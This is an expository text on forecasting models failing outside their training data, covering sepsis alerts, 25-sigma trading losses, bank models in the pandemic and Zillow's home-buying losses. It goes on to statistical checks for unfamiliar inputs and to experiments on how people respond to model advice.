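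Running a model silently, with its scores hidden from staff, avoids that feedback. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) did this for 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The AUC was 0.89 for the definition of sepsis used in training, but 0.94 and 0.85 for two other official definitions. The scores also did not indicate absolute risk. A score of 60 did not mean a 60% chance of sepsis, and at every cut-off, at most half of the flagged patients had it. At a cut-off of 9, which best balanced missed cases and false alarms, the model flagged 21% of visits, and 11% of the flagged visits involved sepsis.

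These figures count each hospital visit once, but staff receive a new score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), compared the two views on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, near Boston. When each stay was counted once, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. When the model was tested every hour on whether sepsis would follow within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Tufts had not retrained the model on its own patients. Other hospitals that had done so reported AUCs between 0.75 and 0.86 for short time horizons, although their methods differed.

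All three evaluations used data from between August 2023 and March 2025, a period that included nothing like the spring of 2020. Dutta and colleagues looked for a week-by-week decline and found none, but their study lasted less than six months. The new version is clearly better in ordinary conditions, but it is unknown how it would perform if the patient population suddenly changed again.

### Loss limits and 25 standard deviations

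Banks and investment funds use past price movements to estimate how much they could lose in a day. They often estimate the loss that should be exceeded on only 1% of days. If daily returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation, or *volatility*, of 1%, that loss is 2.33%. If volatility then triples to 3% and the estimate isn't updated, a 2.33% loss is only 2.33/3 = 0.78 standard deviations from the mean, and losses exceed it on about 22% of days. In a year of 250 trading days, that is about 55 days instead of two or three.

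This failure shows up much sooner than an inaccurate credit score, because each day brings a new outcome. The probability of two or more breaches within ten days would be 0.4% at the old volatility and 68% at the new one. A fund that checks its limits would probably notice the failure within two weeks, but only after taking the losses.

In August 2007, Goldman Sachs announced that its GEO hedge fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. The bank's finance chief, David Viniar, said it had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated that, under a normal distribution, the chance of a loss that large on any one day is about $3 \times 10^{-138}$, or one day in $1.3 \times 10^{135}$ years. Even a loss of 8 standard deviations should occur less than once in the history of the universe. Commentators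 had put the frequency of a 25-standard deviation event at once in 100,000 years.

A much more likely explanation is that the model's standard deviation was wrong for those days. If true volatility had been ten times the model's figure, the same loss would have been a move of 2.5 standard deviations, which occurs on about one day in 161. The number 25 therefore measures how far volatility had moved from the model's estimate, and gives little indication of how rare the losses were.

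Large losses are also more common in real markets than the normal distribution implies. How much this matters depends on which distribution is used instead. Dowd and colleagues dismiss it as irrelevant, arguing that even a probability $10^{100}$ times larger would be negligible. But under Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed model, a loss of 25 standard deviations has a probability of about 0.0014%, or one day in roughly 300 years. Several such days in a row would still be extraordinary if each day were independent, but volatile days tend to cluster.

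*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) uses Bayes' rule to make the same point about Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. At least two of its partners called the losses a 10-standard-deviation event, but such an event is strong evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose an investor had been a million times more confident in the normal distribution than in the *t* distribution above. A loss of 10 standard deviations is about $2.8 \times 10^{19}$ times more likely under the *t* distribution, so after one such day the odds would be about 27 trillion to one against the normal distribution.

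### Bank models in the pandemic

In August 2020, the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their machine-learning models. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports answers from 26 banks, which held about 88% of UK bank assets. Nine of them (about 35%) said their models had performed worse. Bholat and colleagues think the likely cause was large changes in the economy, such as rising unemployment and widespread *forbearance* (lenders letting borrowers postpone mortgage payments). Banks had to recalibrate traditional models as well as machine-learning ones.

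The survey is weak evidence about credit scoring. The question covered all of a bank's machine-learning models, including those for fraud detection and customer service, and the banks could describe the damage only as small or large. The survey also took place about five months after the first lockdown, too early for lenders to know how most recent loans would turn out. The other banks' models may have stayed accurate, or their errors may not have appeared yet.

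Forbearance makes those errors harder to find. A borrower who has lost a job and postponed three payments has not missed any, so their record may look the same as one from a borrower who paid on time. A model that underestimated the risk would appear accurate until forbearance ended. If the bank retrained the model on those records, the model would learn that unemployment has little effect on repayment, which was true only during forbearance.

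A credit model's training data usually contain only approved applicants, so a lender that relaxes its standards is extrapolating. Emergency lending gave banks data on some borrowers they would normally have rejected. For the government's Bounce Back Loans to small businesses, the state guaranteed the full amount and banks did not assess whether applicants could repay. Data from these loans extend the model's training range, but the loans had unusual terms, and repayment on an ordinary loan could differ.

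The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) argues that economic data and past patterns could not have predicted the downturn, and recommends continuous monitoring instead of one-off validation. But banks can monitor accuracy only as repayments come in, and during the pandemic they also had to wait for forbearance to end.

### Zillow's home-buying business

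Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes directly from their owners in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers, then renovating and reselling them. On 2 November 2021 it announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million in its third-quarter results because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter.

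Zillow's home-buying business needed accurate price forecasts three to six months ahead. Zillow (2021) said on its earnings call that it had used historical data and simulations to test whether it could make them, and that it had aimed to keep its margin per home within 2 percentage points of break-even. The margin was 5.8% in the second quarter, and the company expected between −5% and −7% in the fourth. Rich Barton, its chief executive, said that home prices had risen at an unprecedented rate and that the forecasts had been wrong in both directions. The high second-quarter margin was therefore also a result of forecasting error.

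The size of the loss depended on how many homes Zillow bought and how much it offered, as well as on its forecasts. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. Zillow's published results do not divide the loss between forecasting errors and purchasing decisions. Most of the further loss it expected in the fourth quarter was on homes it had already contracted to buy, so even a perfect forecast in November could not have prevented that part.

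Zillow also bought homes faster than it could renovate and sell them. In October it had stopped signing new purchase contracts, and National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) quotes its explanation at the time, a renovation backlog and "operational capacity constraints". Home sales brought in $1.19 billion in the third quarter, compared with the $1.45 billion Zillow had expected. At an average sale price of about $387,000, the shortfall equals about 680 homes. Delays also made the price forecasts less reliable, because homes sold longer after the forecasts were made.

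The write-down also relied on a forecast, because accounting rules required Zillow to compare what it had spent on each home, including renovation, with the expected sale price minus selling costs. The $304 million averages about $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter, or 8% of the average sale price, but some of that is renovation and selling costs rather than pricing error. The forecast turned out to be too pessimistic. Zillow (2022) told shareholders in February 2022 that it had sold homes faster and on better terms than it had projected. This doesn't show that the business would have become profitable, but it fits Barton's complaint that prices were hard to predict in either direction.

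### Buying the overestimated houses

A company that bases its offers on its own estimates tends to overpay even if those estimates are right on average. Suppose three houses are each worth $400,000, and a model estimates their values at $380,000, $400,000 and $420,000, for an average error of zero. The company offers these amounts. If the owners know what their houses are worth and sell only for more, the company buys just the third house and overpays by $20,000.

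Zillow had the conditions for this effect. In Zillow's *Z Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), Barton said that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer went on to sell to the company. Let $e$ be the error of an estimate as a share of the home's value, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Let $a$ be the share of owners who accept, and $\rho$ the correlation between the error and an owner's inclination to accept. If both follow a normal distribution, the average error on the homes bought is

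$$E[e \mid \text{accepted}] = \rho\,\sigma\,\frac{\phi(z_a)}{a},$$

where $z_a$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $a$, and $\phi$ is the height of the bell curve at that point. For $a = 10\%$, the fraction is 1.75. With $\sigma = 5\%$, the company overestimates the homes it buys by 8.8% if owners respond only to the error, and by 2.6% if $\rho$ is 0.3 because many of them sell for speed or convenience. Zillow has not published the figures needed to estimate $\rho$, so the size of the effect on its losses is unknown. Its profit in the spring of 2021 shows that an unexpectedly fast rise in prices could outweigh it.

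The same selection also happens between cities. Suppose a company makes equally many offers in two cities, and its model overestimates prices by 5% in one and underestimates them by 5% in the other. If 15% of owners accept in the first city and 5% in the second, three-quarters of the homes it buys are in the city where it overpays, and its average overestimate is 2.5%. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021, in *Fortune*) describes a Bank of America analysis of more than 300 homes that Zillow had on sale, which found large overpayments in some places. That pattern is consistent with selection between cities, but the sample left out homes that Zillow had already sold, which may have been the better purchases.

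A company can estimate the average overpayment from its past purchases and lower its offers to compensate. But lower offers lead some owners to decline, and those who still accept tend to be the ones whose homes the model overestimated most. The correction also becomes outdated when the market changes, because the bias is proportional to the model's typical error, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ doubles from 5% to 10%, the overestimate in the example with $\rho = 0.3$ rises from 2.6% to 5.3%, even though the model's average error over all homes is still zero.

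## Checks that detect unfamiliar inputs, and what they miss

An organisation can compare a model's inputs with the training data before it uses a forecast, whereas outcomes show that the model is failing only after people have acted on its forecasts. Some checks compare one new case with the training data, so the organisation can hold back a single forecast. Others test a batch of new cases together and can detect changes too small to notice in any one of them.

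The inputs to a load forecast include predicted rather than actual temperatures. If the weather forecast misses a freeze, the inputs look ordinary and no check on them will raise an alarm. A check may also raise an alarm about a day that turns out milder than predicted. The weather forecast for 27 January 2026, for example, was 6°F too cold.

### Limits on each input

The simplest check stores the lowest and highest values of each input in the training data and flags any new value outside them. PJM confirmed that temperatures during Elliott were outside its training sample, so this check would have flagged the storm if the weather forecast was cold enough.

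Limits also catch some data errors. For example, if a lender enters an applicant's monthly income as annual, the debt share comes out as 3.6, which is above the limit. Entering annual income as monthly gives 0.025, which passes because some applicants have almost no debt.

One faulty record can widen the limits permanently. Analysts can guard against this by setting the limits at, say, the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles, but the check on each input then flags 1% of ordinary cases.

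### A sharp drop between two ordinary temperatures

Limits on individual inputs cannot detect an unusual combination of them. Suppose a load model takes yesterday's and today's mean temperatures as inputs and was trained on 300 winter days. In the training data, both temperatures average 2 °C, with a standard deviation of 5 °C and a range from −11 to 15 °C. Cold days tend to follow cold days, so the correlation between the two inputs is 0.9, and the largest drop from one day to the next is 7 °C. If the temperature now falls from 8 °C to −4 °C, both values are only 1.2 standard deviations from the average, but the training data contain no drop of 12 °C.

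*Mahalanobis distance* takes the correlation into account. If $\mu$ is the average of the training inputs and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, the squared distance of a new case $x$ is

$$D^2 = (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu) = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

The second form applies to two inputs with correlation $\rho$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are their distances from the average in standard deviations. For the 12 °C drop, $D^2$ is 28.8. For two successive days at −10 °C it is only 6.1, although both temperatures are much further from the average than those in the drop. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ exceeds 9.2 on 1% of days. A threshold of 9.2 would therefore flag the drop but not the two cold days.

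Linear regression provides the same information as *leverage*, which measures how strongly a forecast depends on the exact slope of the fitted line:

$$h = x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{D^2}{n-1}.$$

In the first form, $X$ is the table of the $n$ training cases, and both $X$ and $x$ include a constant 1 for the intercept. Leverage averages $p/n$ over the training data, where $p$ is the number of coefficients, and a common rule flags any case above two or three times that average. Here the average is 3/300, or 0.01, and the leverage of the 12 °C drop is 0.10.

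Leverage also affects the regression's prediction interval, whose width is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{1 + h}$. A leverage of 0.10 makes the interval only 5% wider, which is correct if load is a linear function of the two temperatures. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, warn that such an interval can be correct given the model even though the data offer little reason to trust the model so far from the observations.

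Leverage and Mahalanobis distance both describe the archive by its centre and spread, so they miss gaps within it. In an archive with only days below 20°F or above 80°F, a day at 50°F gets nearly the lowest possible score on both.

### The convex hull test

King and Zeng's test checks whether a new case lies inside the convex hull of the training data without constructing the hull, whose number of faces can grow as $n^{k/2}$ for $n$ cases and $k$ inputs. For ten years of daily data and ten inputs, that is about $6 \times 10^{17}$ faces. A case is inside the hull if some weighted average of the training cases equals it. Standard linear programming software either finds the weights or establishes that there are none, usually within seconds. The analyst does not have to choose a threshold. In the temperature example, every weighted average of past days has a drop of at most 7 °C, so the 12 °C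 drop is outside the hull.

A single bad record can change this result. Suppose a faulty sensor once recorded 14 °C followed by −10 °C, both within the limits for each input. The new day, at 8 °C followed by −4 °C, is exactly halfway between that record and a day that stayed at 2 °C, so it is now inside the hull. Its squared Mahalanobis distance falls only to about 21, still far above the threshold. King and Zeng assume that analysts remove outliers first.

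The hull test also misses gaps within the past data, so they recommend using a distance measure alongside it. For each past case, they take its difference from the new case on every input, divide each difference by that input's range, and average the results. They then count the share of past cases within a set distance of the new case, roughly the average distance between past cases.

They applied both checks to a common question in political science, which is what would happen if autocracies became full democracies, and the reverse. When they switched the form of government in 5,814 country-years, 71.6% fell outside the hull. A democratic Hungary in 1989 was inside it, with about a quarter of the data close by, while a democratic Saudi Arabia in 1996 was outside, with almost no data nearby.

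King and Zeng also prove that if two models agree at a point in the data, and their slopes never exceed $L_1$ and $L_2$, then at a distance $d$ from that point their forecasts differ by at most $(L_1 + L_2)\,d$. In the invented power system, the heating-degree line and the true load agree at −10 °C and have slopes of 0.6 and 1.1 GW per degree. At −20 °C they could therefore differ by up to 17 GW, but they actually differ by 5 GW, so distance limits a model's error without predicting its size. The proof does not cover models whose forecasts jump, such as tree-based models.

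Critics proposed measures that assume more about the model. In their reply, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2009) accept that their own measures may be too conservative if those assumptions hold, but object that observational data cannot confirm the assumptions. A more basic problem is that the hull test flags nearly every new case when a model has dozens of inputs.

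### Distance to the nearest past case

*Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) develops a check for environmental maps made by training a model on data from a few sampled places and predicting everywhere else. It defines the *area of applicability* as the area where the model's cross-validation error holds on average.

1. Express each input in standard deviations and multiply it by its importance in the model, for example the increase in error when the analyst shuffles that input.
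2. Measure the distance from the new case to the nearest training case.
3. Divide by the average distance between all pairs of training cases. The result is the *dissimilarity index*.
4. Compare the index with a threshold from the training data. For this, calculate the index of each training case using only cases from other folds, the groups that cross-validation holds out in turn, and take the 95th percentile.

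In the temperature example, suppose both inputs are equally important and the nearest past day went from 6 °C to −1 °C. That day is 0.72 standard deviations away, and pairs of past days are 1.65 apart on average, so the index is 0.72 / 1.65 = 0.44. In an archive of this kind, about 95% of days score below 0.15, so the 12 °C drop is well outside that range. In the example of the archive with a gap, the check also flags a 50°F day, because no past case is close to it.

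Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile after running 972 simulations with random forests and European climate data, in which they knew the true values everywhere. With that threshold, the actual error inside the area on average matched the cross-validation error almost exactly. In one case with 50 training points, the cross-validation error was 0.08 on an outcome that ranged from 0 to 1, and the actual error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The index correlated with the size of the error (0.71), whereas disagreement among the forest's trees followed a different pattern from the true errors.

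Software has since adopted other versions of the threshold. *waywiser* (2023), which describes a package for assessing such models, gives the published rule as the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. According to *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), a place is outside if it is more dissimilar than anything observed during cross-validation.

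The threshold also depends on the choice of folds. Meyer and Pebesma placed 500 training points in 50 tight clusters. With random folds, the cross-validation error was 0.021 and the area was small, because nearly every point had a close neighbour in another fold. When they held out whole clusters, the error was 0.039 and the area was much larger. Both estimates were close to the true errors within their areas, which were 0.024 and 0.043. Hourly load data calls for holding out whole days or weeks, because with random folds the check would treat all hours except near-copies of past ones as unfamiliar.

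The index uses only the nearest training case, so one past case is enough to make a new one look familiar. A single day with a 12 °C drop would bring the index for the next such day close to zero, even though one outcome is weak evidence of how load responds. The CAST package therefore also counts how many training cases are nearby. The importance weights are another weakness because they come from the training data. If wind had little effect on load in the mild winters used for training, it gets a low weight, and the index hardly responds to a gale in severe cold.

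A high index need not mean a large error either. Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge this, and add that the link between index and error will be weaker where the inputs predict the outcome poorly. In their simulations, the inputs almost fully determined the outcome.

### Testing a batch of new cases

If every applicant's debt share suddenly falls to about a twelfth of its usual value, each application may stay within the limits, but a day's applications together will differ sharply from the archive. Batch tests, also called drift tests, check for such differences.

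An analyst can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. With 100 of each, the analyst trains it on 50 old and 50 new cases and tests it on the other 100. If the two groups have the same distribution, the classifier should get about half of the test cases right. The analyst flags a change if it gets at least 59 right, which would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. The classifier can detect changes in combinations of inputs, but it has to learn them from the sample, so it often misses a change when the sample is small.

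Another approach applies the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* to each input. The test compares the shares of old and new cases that fall below each possible value and takes the largest gap. With $K$ inputs, analysts usually set the false alarm rate for each test to 5% divided by $K$, so that the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, measured how many cases such tests need. They altered two standard image collections, with changes ranging from faint noise to large rotations and missing categories, and applied each method to batches of 10 to 10,000 images. The best method ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the category probabilities from an existing image classifier rather than on the pixels. The table gives the share of shifts each method detected.

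| Images in the batch | Best method, all shifts | Best method, small shifts | Best method, large shifts | Old-or-new classifier, all shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 0% | 32% | 1% |
| 20 | 28% | 0% | 54% | 3% |
| 100 | 47% | 14% | 82% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 40% | 96% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 54% | 100% | 67% |

Detection also depended on how much of the batch had changed. With 100 images, the best method detected 64% of shifts that affected every image and 25% of those that affected one image in ten.

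More recent work on engineering data fits this pattern. The weighted conformal method of Lawal and colleagues abstained on nearly all cases beyond the training range because of a classifier that tells old cases from new ones. That classifier had batches of 88 to 2,000 cases to learn from, and its task was easy because the whole batch had moved in the same direction.

These sample sizes understate what a load forecaster needs. A month has 720 hours, but neighbouring hours resemble each other, so they carry much less information than 720 independent cases. A test that ignores this will raise too many alarms, and Rabanser and colleagues list the problem as future work. Seasons cause a similar problem. January always differs from the year as a whole, so the analyst has to compare it with earlier Januaries.

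### Why a batch test misses one extreme day

Suppose an operator uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the last 30 days' temperatures with a large archive. At the 5% level, the test raises an alarm if the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions reaches about 0.24. One day colder than everything in the archive adds only 1/30, or about 0.03, to that gap. If the other days are typical, about eight of the 30 would have to be that cold to trigger an alarm.

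The test uses only the order of the values, so a day at −20 °C and a day at −60 °C count the same if both are below the archive's minimum. Shorter batches help little, since the test flags a batch of ten only when the gap reaches about 0.41, which takes five record days. An operator who wants to know whether tomorrow's inputs are unfamiliar needs a check that works on a single case, such as the Mahalanobis distance or the dissimilarity index.

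### Booking times as an early signal

Batch tests are better suited to changes that persist. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from travel. A model forecasts final demand for a date by adding an estimate of the bookings still to come to the bookings so far. In the training data, customers made 60% of bookings at least 30 days before arrival. Then customers start to book later, and make only 40% of bookings by that point.

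If final demand is 1,000 rooms, 600 used to be booked 30 days before arrival, and the model added 400. Now that customers book later, only 400 are booked by then. The model still adds 400, so its forecast of 800 is 20% too low. An analyst who waits for the final figure will discover this a month later, but the distribution of booking times changes as soon as customers start booking later. With steady demand, the share of bookings made within 30 days of arrival rises from 40% to 60%, which a company with thousands of bookings a day can detect almost at once.

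A low count at 30 days could also mean that demand has fallen. The company needs the full spread of booking times to distinguish customers who are booking late from those who aren't booking at all, and even then the first few days may be ambiguous. Late bookings are also part of the final demand, so the company is in effect observing outcomes early. A lender can similarly track first missed payments instead of waiting for defaults, but a grid operator can't observe part of tomorrow's load in advance.

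### Changes that leave the inputs alone

Katz also describes a retailer whose model has learned that a 20% price cut multiplies sales by 2.5. A new competitor starts running frequent promotions, and the same price cut then multiplies sales by only 1.6. For a product that normally sells 100 units, the model forecasts 250 but the retailer sells 160. The forecast is 56% too high, even though the price, the calendar and the promotion flag look as they did before.

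No input check can detect a purely conditional shift, in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs stays the same, however large the batch. The result of a check depends only on the inputs, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate will still raise an alarm 5% of the time after the shift.

Real changes often affect the inputs too, so a check can detect them, but the size of the signal can be misleading. In the air-quality data of Lawal and colleagues, hardly any winter cases had even one input out of range, yet the typical error doubled. In their engine data, the effective sample size was 367 with the new fault and 344 on the random split, so by that measure the new engines overlapped with the old ones at least as much as in the random split.

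As with school closures, adding an input, here the number of competing promotions, can sometimes make the change detectable. This works only for causes that someone has thought to measure.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some monitoring methods estimate a model's current accuracy before outcomes arrive. One reweights old errors to match the new inputs. Another averages the model's confidence, assuming that forecasts with a stated probability of 80% are still right 80% of the time. A third estimates error from how much several models disagree.

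All three methods miss the failure in the retailer's promotion forecasts. The inputs didn't change when the competitor arrived, so the weights, the stated confidence and the disagreement didn't change either. If promotion forecasts used to be off by 5%, each method gives the same estimate of the error before and after it rises to 56%. Any single estimate must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two periods.

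Such methods can work if the analyst knows what kind of change occurred. In the flu example, 80% of patients with flu have a cough, as do 20% of patients without flu. If $\pi$ is the share of patients with flu, the share with a cough is $0.2 + 0.6\pi$. If 38% of the patients in a waiting room have a cough, $\pi$ must be 30%, and the clinic can correct its risk scores without testing anyone. The method that Rabanser and colleagues found best developed from this idea.

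But the calculation assumes that the two coughing rates have stayed the same. If 5% of patients still have flu but a common cold has raised the coughing rate among the others to 36%, about 38% of the room will again be coughing, and the clinic would wrongly conclude that 30% have flu. The clinic cannot distinguish the two situations by counting coughs, but it could by testing a few dozen patients for flu.

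Rabanser and colleagues also use outcomes to judge whether a shift is harmful. They take the new images that the classifier most confidently identifies as new, obtain the correct labels and measure accuracy on those images. This needs far fewer labels than checking everything, but it requires someone who can supply a label on request, as an expert can for a photograph. The correct label for a loan granted yesterday isn't known until the borrower repays or defaults.

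Once outcomes arrive, a simple count of misses can soon reveal the change. An investment fund, for example, can count the days when its losses exceed the daily limit. Katz suggests also fitting a small *shadow model* to recent data. If it clearly beats the deployed model, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both do badly, the cause may be faulty data.

### False alarms

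Rare failures make even a good check wrong most of the time. Suppose a forecast fails badly on two days a year, and a check flags both of them along with 5% of the other 363 days. That gives 20 alarms, of which only two, or 10%, are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of bad days, $s$ the share of them that the check flags and $f$ its false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

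Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% raises that share to 36% if the check still catches both bad days, and to about 22% if it now misses one. Checking many inputs separately raises the false alarm rate again. With 48 independent inputs, each flagging 1% of ordinary days, 38% of ordinary days would set off at least one alarm. Hourly temperatures move together, so the real rate would be lower, but still well above 1%.

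A check can also correctly flag inputs as unfamiliar when the forecast is little or no worse. On the power plant data, a temperature limit would have flagged every hour in the hottest quarter, although errors there grew only modestly. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. Their tests detected the difference, but it did not harm the classifier's accuracy. With enough data, a test will detect differences too small to matter. Rabanser and colleagues even found a harmless shift between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits, because the sixes slant differently.

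Knowing when change is likely can make alarms more reliable. Katz recommends assuming a higher chance of change around known disruptions, such as new prices or product launches, and requiring stronger evidence of change in quiet periods. If one forecast in ten fails during a severe freeze, 69% of the alarms from the check with a 5% false alarm rate would be correct during the freeze, compared with 10% over the whole year.

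How often an alarm needs to be right depends on the cost of the response and the loss it would prevent. Katz's rule is to retrain a model when the probability of a shift exceeds the cost of retraining needlessly divided by the cost of keeping an outdated model. The same reasoning applies to a single forecast. If the response is an hour-long review by an analyst, which costs $150 and would prevent a $50,000 loss on a bad day, the alarm is worth acting on even if it is right only once in 300 times. If the response is to buy $100,000 of reserves to avoid a $500,000 loss, the alarm has to be right at least one time in five.

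By this calculation, the check that is right 10% of the time justifies a review but not the reserves. The calculation assumes that staff give the tenth alarm the same attention as the first. That is doubtful, given the complaints that ended Michigan's sepsis alerts.

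## How people respond to forecasts outside the training range

A flag on an unfamiliar input has no effect until someone decides whether to keep the forecast, change it or set it aside. That person may follow the model's output despite evidence that it is wrong, which researchers call *automation bias*. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is to stop using a model after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than one's own judgement.

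### How selective a reviewer has to be

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice was correct in 75% of trials. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of all trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they made the right choice in only 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the advice.

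Let $e$ be the share of forecasts that are bad, $o_w$ the share of bad forecasts that a reviewer overrides, and $o_c$ the share of good ones. If every override of a bad forecast corrects it and every override of a good one spoils it, review helps only if

$$e\,o_w > (1-e)\,o_c.$$

At the override rates in the experiment, review would do more good than harm only if more than 42% of the forecasts were bad. In the earlier example of a check on load forecasts, 10% of alarms were right over the whole year and 69% during a severe freeze. The same people would therefore do more harm than good by reviewing every alarm all year, but would help during the freeze. If missing a bad forecast does 20 times as much harm as spoiling a good one, the threshold falls to about 3.5%. In practice, override rates would probably change with the share of bad forecasts.

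The experiment also tested whether more information makes people more selective. Some participants received separate advice for each type of data, some received explanations, and some received both. The share of right choices rose from 61.8% with the overall advice alone to 66.9% with both additions, because people followed correct advice more often. When the advice was wrong, responses did not differ detectably between the groups.

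### Young defendants and short biographies

Most experiments on how people respond to model predictions draw their test cases at random from the same data as the training cases, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar conditions. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, deliberately included unfamiliar cases. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, also studied how people rely on models under covariate shift.

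Liu and colleagues used three tasks, each with 1,296 participants recruited online. In two of them, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release or would reoffend within two years. In the third, they guessed a person's profession from a short online biography. The models were trained only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, depending on the task, and on biographies of at least 281 characters. Each participant judged ten cases within that range and ten outside it, which involved younger defendants or shorter biographies. The table gives the accuracy of the models and of people working without them.

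| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The models did little better than a coin toss on young defendants. People's predictions were also worse for this group, so young defendants were probably harder to predict in general, and extrapolation may explain only part of the models' decline.

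Participants agreed with the models about 10 percentage points less often on young defendants than on older ones. The judgements of people who never saw a prediction also matched the models' predictions less often for young defendants, so the drop does not show that participants had noticed the models' weakness. In the profession task, agreement was slightly higher on the unfamiliar cases.

Seeing the model's prediction while deciding generally made people more likely to agree with it when it was wrong, including on cases unlike its training data. On those cases, no group was significantly more accurate than the model alone, even though the models for defendants were very inaccurate.

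Liu and colleagues also gave some participants interactive explanations, which let them change inputs such as a defendant's age or number of prior arrests and see how the prediction changed. Compared with fixed explanations that highlighted the important inputs, they did not make participants more accurate or less likely to follow wrong predictions. Participants in the two defendant tasks still rated the interactive version as more useful, so such ratings are weak evidence that an explanation helps people catch errors.

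### Visible coefficients and unusual apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) tested whether people correct a model's errors better when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a linear regression. Some saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its predictions.

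One of the last apartments was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the apartment far too high. The apartment combined values that were familiar only separately, as severe cold on a public holiday does.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients corrected this price less than those who did not. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as large, had the same result. The reported test statistics imply a gap between the groups of about 0.19 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.34 in the second. If one person were drawn at random from each group in the second experiment, the one who had seen the coefficients would stay closer to the model's price about 60% of the time. This effect is modest, but it is evidence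 against the usual argument for transparency.

Both experiments also included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced. Participants who had the model's help made larger errors in pricing this apartment than participants who had no model, but smaller errors than the model's own. On ordinary apartments, the model's help reduced participants' errors, and copying its predictions would have reduced them further.

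The third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed the order. Participants estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model, and then revised their estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the model with the *weight of advice*,

$$w = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|},$$

where $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ the revised one and $m$ the model's prediction. A dispatcher who expects 54 GW, sees a forecast of 44.4 GW and settles on 50 GW has given the model a weight of 0.42. On ordinary apartments, the weight did not differ significantly between a transparent model with two inputs and an opaque one with eight. It also made no significant difference whether the predictions came from a "model" or a "human expert".

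This time, people who saw the coefficients corrected the unusual prices as well as those who did not. Making their own estimates first may have drawn their attention to the odd layouts. But people were not randomly assigned to estimate before or after seeing the model, so other differences from the first two experiments could also explain the result.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested a warning. For two unusual apartments, half the participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and a request to take this into account. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again corrected less than people who did not, by about 0.35 standard deviations. The warning led to larger corrections overall, and with it the difference between the two groups was no longer significant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients had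 distracted people from the apartment itself.

### Warnings about unfamiliar inputs

Reviewers need to adjust forecasts by different amounts in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Suppose a load forecast is 1 GW too low on ordinary winter days and 10 GW too low in severe cold. A dispatcher who adds 4 GW every time makes the forecast 3 GW too high on ordinary days, a larger error than before, and still leaves it 6 GW too low in severe cold.

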